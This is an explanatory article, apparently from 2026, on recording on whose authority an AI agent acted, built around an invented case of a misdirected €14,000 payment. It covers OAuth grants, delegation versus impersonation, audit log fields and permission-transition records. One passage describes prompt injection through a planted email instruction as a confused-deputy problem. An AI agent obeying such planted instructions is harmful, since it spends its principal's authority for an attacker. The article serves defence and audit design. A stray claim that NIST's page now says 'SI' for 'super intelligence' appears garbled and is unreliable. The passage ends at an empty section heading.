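# Recording on Whose Authority an AI Agent Acted: Principals, Permissions, Approvals and Delegation Chains

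## What a log of actions leaves out

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting in other systems, for example by reading files, changing code, deploying software or paying bills. Those systems keep logs, which are time-stamped lists of the requests they received and what they did in response. When an action turns out to be wrong, investigators usually start from such a log, but they seldom manage to trace the action to the person who authorised it. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works, under limits that can change within minutes, and often through other agents. Engineers and standards bodies are now designing records that would show who the principal was, what limits applied and which agents were involved. Much of this work comes from identity and access management, the branch of computer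 security that deals with who may use which systems and for what.

### A payment of €14,000

In an invented case, Lena, an accounts manager, tells her firm's office agent at 09:00 to pay the week's supplier invoices. She lets it read invoices and make payments of up to €10,000 each until 12:00. At 09:05 the office agent passes invoice reading to one subagent (an agent that another agent starts or instructs) and payments to another. At 09:20 an invoice for €14,000 exceeds the limit. At 09:22 Lena's colleague Omar approves it, which raises the limit to €15,000 for that invoice only. At 09:25 the payment subagent pays it, but to an account number that an email had changed. Omar's prompt showed the supplier and the amount but not the account. The bank's log names only the program that sends the firm's payment orders.

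An investigator at the firm has to find out four things. The first is whether the payment subagent acted for Lena, who gave the instruction, or for the firm, whose money it was. The second is what permission it had, given that the limit had changed three minutes earlier and for one invoice only. The third is who gave approval and what they approved, given that Omar never saw the account number. The fourth is which hops carried the authority to pay from Lena to a subagent that she had not started herself, where a hop is one transfer of authority from one party to the next.

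Even a complete log of every request the firm's agents sent to any service, and every response, would not be enough to establish on whose authority they acted. A log settles a question only if the answer is the same in every history that could have produced that log. If the finance director had given the 09:00 instruction instead of Lena, the agents would have sent the same requests. If Lena's permission had expired at 09:15 and the firm's software had failed to detect this, the payment would have been unauthorized, but the log would be the same. It would also be the same if Omar had refused and a fault had let the payment through anyway, or if the payment subagent had taken its order from the invoice subagent, which had no authority to give one.

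Giving an instruction, setting a limit and approving a request are also actions, so a complete log would include them, and most of the remedies involve recording them. But adding entries is not enough. An entry with Omar's name, the word "approve" and the time 09:22 omits the text he saw and doesn't link his decision to the order sent at 09:25. An investigator can guess the link from the times when there is one invoice, but not reliably when there are forty invoices and three people approving them.

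The Better Identity Coalition, which represents companies that deal in digital identity, has made a similar point to the US government. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its comments, the coalition argued that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when an agent fails, and that to do so they must clearly separate what a human intended from what the agent executed. The coalition wants the terms of the delegation and the context of each transaction to be auditable, as well as the identities.

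### One OAuth grant, step by step

A party shows that it has authority to access a computer system by presenting a credential, which is a secret or signed object such as a password or token. A token is usually short-lived and specifies who may do what and until when. Programs most commonly receive tokens through OAuth, a family of specifications for creating, protecting and delivering them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that OAuth is also the main method of authorizing agents in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

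With OAuth, Lena can give a program limited access to read her firm's invoices without sharing her password. If she shared the password, the program could do everything she can do, and she could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth involves two systems besides Lena and the program. The authorization server checks identity and consent and issues tokens. The service, in this example an online invoice archive, receives the program's requests and carries them out.

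1. The firm registers the office agent with the authorization server, which gives the agent an identifier and a credential of its own. This happens once, in advance.
2. The agent sends Lena's browser to the authorization server with its identifier and the scope that it wants. A scope is a label for what a token permits, here perhaps `invoices.read`.
3. The authorization server asks Lena to sign in. Her password goes to that server, and the agent never receives it.
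4. The server shows her which program wants access and to what, and she agrees.
5. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a code that works once and soon expires.
6. The agent passes the code directly to the authorization server, together with its own credential. Because the code has travelled through a browser, where someone might copy it, the server does not accept it alone.
7. The server checks both and issues an access token.
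8. The agent attaches the token to each request. The archive checks that the token is genuine, current and wide enough in scope, and returns the invoices.

OAuth leaves the format of the token open. Many systems use a JSON Web Token, a short piece of structured text that the authorization server signs, so that a service can detect any alteration. Each named statement inside it is a claim. Lena's token might contain these:

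| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The firm's authorization server | The system that issued the token |
| Subject | Lena | The person whose access the token carries |
| Client | The office agent | The program that obtained the token |
| Audience | The invoice archive | The service that should accept it |
| Scope | `invoices.read` | What the token permits |
| Expiry | 12:00 | When it stops working |

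If the archive copies the token's claims into its log, an investigator can identify the person, program and permission behind every invoice the agent opened. But if the office agent hands its own token to the invoice subagent at 09:05, the archive receives the same six values and has no sign that another party is now acting. Delegation tokens are designed to fix this by adding the intermediate actors. The token also lacks Omar's approval, because he gave it after the authorization server had issued the token.

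For payments, the firm uses a shorter form of OAuth called the client credentials grant, which is common between companies. A program presents its own credential and receives a token in its own name. This skips steps 2 to 5, so no person is involved. The firm's software client has such a token from the bank, so the bank correctly records the party it dealt with, but Lena, Omar and both subagents took no part in the exchange.

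An agent may also alternate between working independently and working on behalf of a user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, concludes that such agents need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails. An investigator needs to know what kind of grant was behind each request, because it can differ between two requests the same agent makes a second apart.

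### Authentication, authorization and attribution

Authentication establishes which party is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. Attribution comes afterwards and establishes whose act it was and who has to answer for it. At 09:25 the bank authenticated the software client and found that it was entitled to make payments, both correctly under the bank's rules. Attribution is still unresolved, and stricter versions of the same two checks would not have resolved it.

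The identity consultant Heather Flanagan points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether that software should have access. "Which software" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a program or one running instance of it. At a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, the groups working on OAuth and on the identity of running programs discussed how loosely people have treated this difference. The firm may run the same payment subagent fifty times in a morning, and a client identifier that covers all fifty runs is of little use to someone who wants to know about the one at 09:25.

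The authentication itself also has a weakness. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, makes this point about both bearer tokens and API keys, the fixed passwords that many programs use. Neither proves identity, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. So when the software client's name appears in the bank's log, the firm knows that some party held the client's token, which is slightly less than knowing that the client sent the order. Newer methods narrow the gap by making the sender prove that it also holds a matching secret key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

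Not every log should contain every name. Flanagan observes that a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning which person gave it. The bank has to know that the firm stands behind the order, but it has no obvious need to know that Lena was at work that morning, and the archive has no need to know what Omar approved. Privacy matters more for private users, because an agent's instructions can reveal a medical condition or a search for a new job. Flanagan also fears that identifiers meant to establish trust in agents will let services link one person's activities across the web. That seems right. Attribution requires only that somebody with good reason to ask can later match the bank's entry to the firm's own records, which depends on how the records fit together.

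### The questions NIST has asked

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues presents these problems as questions for public comment, open from 5 February to 2 April 2026. It prepares a project on applying existing identity standards to agents at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems out of commercial products. Under authorization, Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's where a person has to approve steps. Under auditing, they ask how to make agents' logs of their actions and intentions tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to ensure non-repudiation (evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny later what it did) and "binding back to human authorization".

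Binding an action to an authorization takes more than linking identities. The paper's areas of work include linking users' identities to agents and linking actions to the identity of the agent that took them. In this case, those two links would trace the payment to the payment subagent and from there to Lena. But Lena's limit did not allow this payment. Omar made the decision that let it through, and no link between identities leads to him, however strong the cryptography. To bind the action to an authorization, the firm would have to tie the 09:25 order to the 09:22 decision and to the words on Omar's screen. With that evidence, Omar could not deny having approved €14,000 for that supplier, and nobody could claim that he had approved the account.

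The project will begin with agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they use, and will leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. That plan fits the firm's side of the case well but the bank's side less well, because the bank receives requests from a customer's program and cannot see the agents behind it.

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on the results. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and takes further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). NIST also held a separate consultation on the security of agents in general,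 and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

NIST's August post draws its topics partly from comments on the concept paper, and the failures it describes are old ones. People give agents their own passwords, and a service that receives the password cannot distinguish the agent from its owner. Developers also run agents inside their own accounts on their own machines, which makes the agent's actions just as hard to distinguish from the developer's in the record. Firms that try to restore accountability by asking a person to approve each step run into consent fatigue, in which users who get too many prompts learn to click "allow" without reading. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack in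 which criminals flood a victim with sign-in notifications until the victim accepts one. Any log will include a click made this way, but the click is poor evidence that the user considered the request and decided to approve it.

To fix this, they propose giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the identity of the user or system that operates it. They argue that existing standards already provide much of what a firm needs to do this internally. It is harder for consumer services, because a shop or an airline has little or no control over the identity of the agents its customers use. If a customer has shared a password with an agent, the business may not be able to tell that an agent is involved.

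## The principal: for whom the agent acted

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An agent acts on a party's behalf when it uses authority that the party gave it, directly or through others, to make a request in the party's name. The principal stays the same even if the agent exceeds its authority, as the payment subagent would have done if it had paid the €14,000 invoice before Omar approved it. The party that benefits from a request is not necessarily the principal. Whoever changed the account number by email gained from the payment but had no authority to give, so the agent did not act on that person's behalf.

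### Five roles in one payment

Four other roles are easy to confuse with the principal, because one party often fills several of them.

| Role | Meaning | In the 09:25 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The firm, as far as the bank is concerned; Lena, within the firm |
| Actor | The party that makes a given request | The payment subagent within the firm; the firm's software client at the bank |
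| Account owner | The party in whose name the service keeps the account | The firm |
| Deployer | The organisation that configures and runs the agent | The firm |
| Person responsible | The person who has to answer for the agent's conduct | Whoever the firm's rules name |

The firm appears in so many rows because it runs its own agent and pays from its own account. If it rented the office agent from a software company, that company would be the deployer but not the principal, because it has no authority over the firm's money to delegate. The person responsible for an agent may have even less to do with the payment. South and colleagues describe an experimental extension to SCIM, a protocol that firms use to create and delete accounts across their systems, which would give each agent a directory entry with its own owners. An investigator could call an owner, but that owner may never have asked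 the agent to do anything.

Whether the subagent acted for Lena or for the firm depends on who needs to know. Lena can pay the suppliers only because the firm employs her to do it, so the authority she passed on was the firm's. The bank needs to know that the subagent acted for the firm. Within the firm, where every payment is the firm's, it is more useful to know that the subagent acted for Lena. A record with only one field for the principal will omit either Lena or the firm.

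Much of the literature uses "principal" more broadly. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources and apply the term to any party whose identity, authority, obligations or accountability matter when an agent uses a tool. They arrange these parties in five layers: the human user, the operator or deployer, the main agent that plans the task, its subagents, and the tools and services themselves. This helps an engineer find where authorization can fail, but it leaves an investigator with five candidates for the principal. The scheme also treats the human user as the source of legitimate authority. That fits a private customer better than an employee like Lena, whose authority comes from the organisation, one layer down.

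*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, keeps to the narrow sense. It calls the human or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts the "user", and its sample record of an action has separate fields for the actor and the party it acted for. But even this draft is inconsistent about the subject of a token. The text makes a human user the subject of every token in a run, but in the sample token the subject is the agent, and the user appears only in a list of the parties involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders. Until conventions settle, an investigator can't assume that "subject" means the principal.

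### Impersonation and delegation

How an agent's request appears in a log depends largely on whether the agent impersonates its principal or acts by delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both terms. A party that impersonates another has all of the other's rights within some defined context and is indistinguishable from it there. A party acting by delegation keeps its own identity and explicitly acts as the other's representative. Neither term applies if a party acts only for itself.

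The standard lets a program exchange one token for another. The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the party it wants to act for, and can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. Delegation requires an actor token, so without one the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even when the program sends an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. In a JSON Web Token, the `act` claim identifies the acting party and can also hold earlier actors.

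If the invoice subagent obtains its own token in this way, the invoice archive might log its request in either of these forms:

```
Impersonation:  subject=lena                          action=read-invoice
Delegation:     subject=lena  actor=invoice-subagent  action=read-invoice
```

From the impersonation entry, an investigator would conclude that Lena opened the invoice herself. Evidence of what really happened may exist elsewhere, because the authorization server normally authenticates the program that asks for the exchange. Jones and colleagues note that some parts of the identity system may hold information about an impersonation, but the standard doesn't require it. They add that impersonation can be limited in scope or time, or to a single use. An impersonating agent therefore need not be more powerful than a delegated one, but nobody can pick out its actions afterwards.

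The main argument South and colleagues made for the OpenID Foundation in October 2025 is that accountability and forensic work both fail when a service logs an agent's call exactly as it would log the user's own. If the token identifies both the user and the agent, the service or a gateway in front of it can record who authorised the action and which instance of the agent performed it. They regard agents that operate a browser or a desktop as the worst case, because these agents work through screens made for people and bypass the controls on programs. The service can then barely tell the agent from its user.

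South and colleagues also consider tasks that outlast a user's session. An agent that arranges a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits may need days or weeks, and a token tied to someone's sign-in doesn't last that long. They want such an agent to have a lasting identity, separate from the user's. They concede that this identity would be a valuable target for attackers, so the firm must be able to remove it quickly from every system that recognises it.

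Impersonation persists partly because many services can't record a second name. For these, South and colleagues suggest a gateway that accepts a detailed agent token and exchanges it for the plain API key that the older service expects. The service's log still has only one name, so the gateway's log is the only record of both. A firm that deletes its gateway logs after a month is left with one name for any older action, as with impersonation. In its reply to NIST's request for information on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a wider mismatch between what people expect of agent technology and what developers have implemented.

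### Quoting someone and acting for them

A delegation record contains two names, but a person's name in a record doesn't prove that the person agreed to anything. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, made this distinction exact in 1993. Their logic is meant for deciding whether a computer should grant a request that reaches it through other computers. The parties can be people, machines or cryptographic keys, and "says" is a technical term for making any statement or request, for example by signing it. If A is a person and B an agent, the main expressions are these:

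- "A says s" means that A makes the statement or request s.
- "B speaks for A", written B ⇒ A, means that whatever B says, A counts as having said too.
- "B quoting A", written B|A, says s if B says that A says s. A need not have authorised this.
- "B for A" says s if B says that A says s and A has delegated to B.
- "A controls s" means that if A says s, the service accepts s.

Suppose the office agent sends the invoice archive a signed request, r, with Lena's name in it. The archive checks the signature and can conclude that the agent says that Lena says r, or (B|A) says r. Nothing in this exchange has come from Lena, and any program with a signing key could have put her name there. But suppose the archive also has a certificate, signed by Lena, that the agent is her delegate, which the logic writes as "B serves A". It can then apply a further rule, in which ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies":

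((B|A) says r) ∧ (B serves A) ⊃ (B for A) says r

The archive has identified the request as coming from the agent acting for Lena. It then checks its access list to determine whether to grant the request. Abadi and colleagues thought a system that relies on quoting alone could hardly be satisfactory in general.

Impersonation has a counterpart in the logic. If Lena says that the agent speaks for her, she gives it all her powers, and its statements count as hers. The conclusion then names only Lena, as the log does. Treating "B for A" as a separate party allows finer decisions. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a file server refuses a workstation known to be malicious, even though a legitimate user has signed in there. The server may also let a trusted machine read a program file that the user has permission only to run, because the machine is expected not to show the user the contents.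 The server could make neither decision if it had only the user's name.

Under the formal definition of "for", an agent without authority can count as acting for someone if an authorized agent makes the same request. The logic defines B for A as (B ∧ D)|A, where D is an imaginary party that vouches for delegations, so B for A says s when B and D both say that A says s. Suppose the payment subagent properly orders a payment for Lena, and the invoice subagent, which has no authority to pay, sends the same order in her name. D vouches for what Lena is supposed to have said, regardless of which agent repeated it, so the invoice subagent also counts as acting for her. Abadi and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising and accept it to keep two properties they want. It does little harm to an access decision, because a party with authority did make the request. An investigator, however, needs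 to know which subagent had the authority, so the records must include the delegation itself, with the delegate's name.

Many logs record that an agent named a user but include no proof that the user authorized it. The sample action record from Kühlewind and Birkholz identifies an agent as the actor and a user as the party it acted for, but leaves the cryptographic proof in the token. Unless somebody keeps the token or a separate record of the delegation, only the service's note of the user's name survives. A reader can test an entry by checking whether it can be traced to something the user did, such as signing a grant or giving consent at the authorization server. With OAuth, the proof usually comes from the server that obtained the user's consent, so its value depends on trusting that server.

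### What AWS and Microsoft record

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, records requests to its services in a log called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the part of an entry that identifies the caller can include several parties at once:

| Field | Party it identifies |
|---|---|
| `sessionIssuer` | The role or user from which the caller obtained temporary credentials |
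| `sourceIdentity` | The original user, if an administrator has set this up |
| `onBehalfOf` | The employee for whom the caller made the request, as an identifier in a staff directory |
| `invokedBy` | The AWS service that made the request, if one did |
| `invokedByDelegate` | The account of an outside provider that is using temporary access |

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that people and programs can take on temporarily, and its name is often the most prominent one in a log entry. In AWS's example of a request made by an outside provider, the role is called Alice and belongs to the customer. Only the `invokedByDelegate` field shows that another company's account made the request, so an investigator who read only the role name would wrongly attribute the request to Alice.

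The fields also differ in strength as evidence. The party that takes on a role supplies the value of `sourceIdentity`, so the log entry only repeats what that party stated, although the role's policy controls who may supply a value. The `onBehalfOf` field is stronger evidence because the entry can also include the access token's identifier, and an investigator can use the two together to find the user and the session. However, not all AWS services log `onBehalfOf`, according to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*.

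AWS also marks some requests as coming from AI. Agents often reach its services through MCP servers, programs that offer them tools using the Model Context Protocol. On the MCP servers AWS runs, it automatically adds markers to every further call, and customers can write access rules that use these markers to separate AI-driven actions from human ones. The markers show the route a request took, so they would be missing if an agent used its owner's credentials to call AWS another way.

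Separate log entries provide evidence of delegation. When an agent connects to the AWS MCP Server through OAuth, AWS logs one event when the user authorises the agent's program and another when it issues or refreshes a token. Both events include the program's identifier. An investigator who links them to the agent's later calls has a record of the user authorising the program, as well as the user's name.

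Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, records agents under identity types that existed before agents did. It logs changes to an agent's blueprint, or template, as application events. It logs the activity of the agent's own identity as service principal events, the kind it records for programs. Some agents also have user accounts, and these appear as user events. To tell which events involve agents, an investigator has to check the `agentType` property, which Entra can attach to the party that initiated an event, the party that performed it and the thing it affected.

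Programs reach mail, files and other data through Microsoft Graph, whose activity logs don't currently separate agents from other callers. The logs record an agent's request as coming from an application, or from a user if the agent has a user account, so a "user" in them may be an agent rather than a person. To identify the agents, Microsoft advises joining the entries with Entra's sign-in logs. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing monitoring rules for the sign-in logs don't recognise the new `agentType` values. Microsoft calls agents that work on demand for a signed-in user "assistive agents". Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, gives them a separate investigation, on the ground that the danger depends on whom such an agent is working for.

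### Hard cases

Many people may use one service account, and its owner is not the principal of each request made through it. One of AWS's agent products has a web application whose users all share a single operator role. AWS records each user's identifier in the session's `sourceIdentity`, so an investigator can trace a request such as starting a task to one person. The agent's own calls to other AWS services appear under the agent's role, so an investigator has to connect entries under two roles to trace one of those calls to a person. If people share a key and no such identifier is recorded, an investigator can conclude only that someone who had the key made the request.

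A scheduled run may have no user present. Suppose Lena had set up the payment job to run every week and then left the firm. The job would still be using authority that she passed on, but she could hardly still be its principal. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a program to be the principal in runs without people. That may be enough for a token format, but a program can't be held responsible for a payment. It makes more sense to name the firm as principal and record separately who created the schedule, when, and who has taken charge of it since.

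A working credential shows only that someone delegated authority at some point, not that the delegation still stands. Abadi and colleagues worried that a delegation certificate might stay valid for hours after the user had left a machine. Their remedy was an extra key that the machine erases when the user leaves, which makes the certificate useless. This wouldn't suit a weekly job, which has to keep running in its creator's absence. The firm must instead decide whether to renew or withdraw the delegation, and it should record that decision.

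Several people may also instruct one agent. South and colleagues imagine a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to coworkers who have no right to see them. OAuth was designed for a program that acts for one person, and South and colleagues know of no popular protocol for shared agents.

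In the 1993 logic, if A and A′ are two people, "B for (A ∧ A′)" makes a request only when B makes it for A and also for A′. An agent that acted only on this basis could use only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares. If the agent instead acts for whoever asked last, its principal changes from message to message. One name for the whole session will then be wrong for part of it, so the record needs a principal for each request.

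Surapani and colleagues raise the case of a user who asks for something that the operator's policy forbids. Suppose Lena tells the agent to pay a supplier that the firm has barred. If the agent complies, it acts on her instruction, so the firm's records show her as the principal, even though nobody was entitled to order the payment. The bank doesn't know about the ban and has a valid order from the firm's client, so its records show the firm as the principal, as usual. Both records are correct, and the firm can resolve the matter with Lena only if it has recorded her instruction together with the rule she broke.

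An instruction planted in a document is a harder case still. Language models read instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an agent that opens an email may follow a command in it, an attack known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. Under the logic of 1993, because Lena has delegated to the agent and the agent presents the planted command as her request, the request comes from "the agent for Lena", although she never made it. The word "for" therefore establishes that the principal delegated to the agent, but not that she wanted this particular thing.

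So the attacker doesn't become the principal, and Lena's name in the record is correct but misleading on its own. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a graph of who passed authority to whom separate from a graph of where each piece of content came from. In the payment case, the delegation graph leads from the payment subagent to Lena, and the content graph leads from the account number to the email. An investigator who has only the delegation graph will question Lena about an account she doesn't know about.

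### Whether the record needs a person's name

The argument for naming a person in every record starts with liability. An investigator can question Lena and the firm can discipline her, but nobody can question or discipline an identifier. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, because knowing the parties and their authority helps determine who bears the loss if an agent exceeds its owner's budget. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, who should also be able to contest it. People can contest an action taken in their name only if someone can connect it to them.

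South and colleagues point out that the traceability an audit needs also lets services track a person and build a profile of them. Engineers have several ways to keep a person traceable without putting their name in every log, but each makes an investigator's work harder.

The simplest option is a pseudonym. Jones and colleagues advise putting only the minimum of necessary data into tokens, which may mean keeping the user anonymous or pseudonymous. AWS's `onBehalfOf` field works much like a pseudonym, since it contains a long identifier and a reference to the directory but not the employee's name. The investigator has to look up the identifier and needs access to the directory to do so. If the firm erases the directory entry when the employee leaves and keeps no copy, the investigator can no longer identify the employee from the pseudonym, just as they never could from an anonymous record.

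A pseudonym that stays the same everywhere still lets services link their records about a person. The issuer can prevent this by giving each service a different identifier, so that Lena has one at the invoice archive and another at the bank. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest doing the same with the identifier that links the records of one task, wherever services don't need to join their records. The investigator then can't match two services' logs directly and has to ask the issuer to translate every identifier. This is tolerable for one payment, but slow for an incident that involves dozens of services, and impossible if the issuer has closed or refuses to help. The draft also allows a shared identifier that only chosen auditors can decrypt. These auditors don't need the issuer to translate, but somebody has to choose them before anyone knows what will go wrong.

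According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, audit information that travels with a request to another organisation can reveal not only names but also how large a task is, how its steps connect and which parties took part earlier. They propose replacing the list of parties with an opaque reference and recording what the reference stands for only in the sender's own records. The bank would then have a string in its log that it couldn't interpret, but the firm could look it up and find Lena, the office agent and the payment subagent.

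The drawback is that if the firm denies having authorised the payment, the bank has to ask the firm itself what the reference means, and the firm has an interest in the answer. To reduce this problem, the firm could lodge a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with an independent log at the time of payment, much as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose for records of conversations. The firm could then still withhold the list but could not substitute another. Registering the hash would still reveal that an interaction took place at that time.

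## Permissions: what the agent was allowed to do at that moment

"Permitted" in a log entry usually means only that a service checked a request and let it through. An investigator needs to know whether the principal had allowed that particular act at that time. That depends on the agent's authorization state, which is everything it may do at a given moment. The payment subagent's authorization state differed at 09:10, 09:25 and 12:01, and the bank's log contains none of the three states.

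### Four permissions behind one log entry

A log entry often has a single field for permissions, although an investigator may need four different facts:

| Permission | Meaning | In the 09:25 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | What the principal, or someone entitled to decide for it, allowed | Up to €10,000 per payment, and up to €15,000 for one invoice |
| Carried | What the credential shown to the service permits | Payments from the firm's account, with no limit |
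| Enforced | What the service would have let through | Any order from the firm's software that passes the bank's own checks |
| Used | What the request did | €14,000 to the changed account number |

A program can ask for a token that permits less than the user granted. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell point out in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that this leaves the user's earlier authorization unchanged, so a narrow token doesn't show that the user withdrew the rest. The bank token permits more than the grant, because the bank issued it to the firm's software without knowing about Lena's limit. A service can also allow less than the token does, for example if it has its own daily maximum, or allow more, if it checks that the token is genuine but ignores the limits inside.

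If the token permits no more than the principal granted, and the service enforces everything in the token, then the principal allowed any request the service accepts. The bank token had no limit, so the bank's acceptance of the order doesn't show whether the order was within Lena's limit.

The enforced permission is the hardest to recover, because a log contains only the decisions the service made. The bank accepted €14,000, but the investigator can't infer from that whether it would have accepted €140,000. To find out, the investigator needs the bank's rules and settings as they stood at 09:25. Without them, the firm can't tell whether anything outside its own software would have caught a larger error.

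Connecting the permission to the request is easier. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record of each decision, made before the request goes out. This record contains a hash of the request the system authorized, and a paired record contains a hash of the request it sent. If the hashes match, the content didn't change in between. But Munoz, who works for a vendor, reports that the existing implementation doesn't yet fill in the party the agent acts for. Its records can therefore prove that a system allowed an exact request, but not on whose behalf the agent made it.

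### What the scope "payments" leaves out

The bank token might have the scope `payments`. That is enough to stop the firm's software from changing the account's address, but not to stop a payment that is too large or goes to the wrong person. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote their standard, known as RFC 9396, for this kind of case. It adds a structured field, `authorization_details`, to OAuth's requests and tokens. For the €14,000 invoice, the two forms might look like this:

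```
scope: payments

authorization_details: [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "14000.00"},
  "creditorName": "[supplier]",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "[supplier's account number]"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "[invoice number]"
}]
```

The structured form gives the amount, the payee and, in the last field, the purpose. The purpose is free text, so the bank can check that an order repeats it, but not that the supplier delivered anything.

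With a token like this, the bank could have refused any order that didn't match. If the token had contained the supplier's real account number, the 09:25 payment would have failed. If the false number had already been in the request for the token, the bank would have paid, but the investigator would know that the error came before the permission.

This object permits one exact payment, whereas Lena set a ceiling for each payment and an end time. RFC 9396 has no general field for a ceiling. The authorization server controls which types of permission exist and which fields they have, and it must reject any field it doesn't recognise. The firm therefore can't put "at most €10,000 each" into a bank token unless the bank has defined a way to express it. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way for programs to discover how a service describes its types.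 The draft also defines an error for requests whose authorization details are insufficient. If a service logged that error, an investigator could tell a request that exceeded its permission from one that failed because of a fault.

RFC 9396 has no standard method for deciding whether one set of authorization details permits more than another, because that depends on the service. For example, permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. So even if a token contains full details, an investigator also needs the service's definitions to interpret them.

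The program's request is also poor evidence of what the user granted. The user may agree to less, or may choose bank accounts on the consent screen, which the authorization server then adds to the details. The server must return the details as granted but may leave out some values, so its stored record of the grant is a better source than the program's copy.

### Permission as a state that changes

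A token describes what an agent was allowed to do when the token was issued. To cover later changes, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an authorization transition record, which a system would write whenever an agent's permission changes. Its main fields are the previous state, the new state, the trigger and the party responsible. It also includes a time, a reference to an earlier event and a trace identifier shared by all the records of one task. In the draft's example, a user's approval adds `calendar.write` to the agent's existing `calendar.read` permission. Other triggers include a first grant, a narrowing of scope, a revocation and an expiry.

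*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request for a meeting to form a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force. It lists how permissions changed during execution among the questions that are hard to answer with existing mechanisms.

The records, taken in order, are meant to show the permission in force at any point in a task. An investigator could replay them like this:

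1. Collect the task's transition records and its delegation records, using the trace identifier.
2. Put them in order. Where two machines' clocks disagree, follow the references to earlier events.
3. Start with no permission.
4. Take each record up to the moment in question. Check that its previous state matches the state reached so far, then adopt its new state.
5. Remove any permission whose end time has passed, even if no system recorded the expiry.
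6. Compare the request with what remains.

The check in step 4 can expose a missing record. If the firm had lost the record of Omar's approval, the next record's previous state would include a €15,000 exception that no earlier record had introduced. Step 5 is necessary because a token can expire without any system taking an action.

For the payment subagent, the records would be:

| Time | Previous state | New state | Trigger | Party responsible |
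|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | No permission | Up to €10,000 per payment until 12:00 | Delegation | Office agent |
| 09:22 | Up to €10,000 per payment until 12:00 | The same, plus up to €15,000 for one invoice until 12:00 | Approval | Omar |
| 12:00 | Both limits | No permission | Expiry | Lena, who set the end time at 09:00 |

The replay shows a limit of €10,000 at 09:10, so a payment of €14,000 would have been unauthorized then. At 09:25, the amount was within the exception for that invoice. The permissions included no condition on the account number, so the replay shows that nobody had restricted the account, but not that anybody had approved the false one. At 12:01, the subagent was not allowed to make any payments.

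The answer for 12:01 depends on how fully the system records each new state. Omar raised the limit for one invoice, and the table is based on the assumption that his exception ended when Lena's permission did. If the 09:22 record contained only "limit raised to €15,000", an investigator couldn't tell whether the subagent could still have paid that invoice at 12:01.

The proposed record also lacks a field for the agent whose permission changed. The draft's example identifies the user who approved the change, but not the agent. A record of one agent working alone wouldn't need this field, but Lena's two subagents had different permissions under the same trace identifier.

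Transition records alone can't show whether a permission has been used up. Omar approved a higher limit "for that invoice only", but didn't say whether it covered more than one payment. If the subagent had paid the invoice again at 09:30, the replay would still show an exception of €15,000. To tell whether the first payment had used up the exception, the investigator would have to include payments in the replay, and the firm would need a rule about repeat payments. The investigator would also need the payments to work out how much of a daily spending limit was left.

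### A revocation that one service has not received

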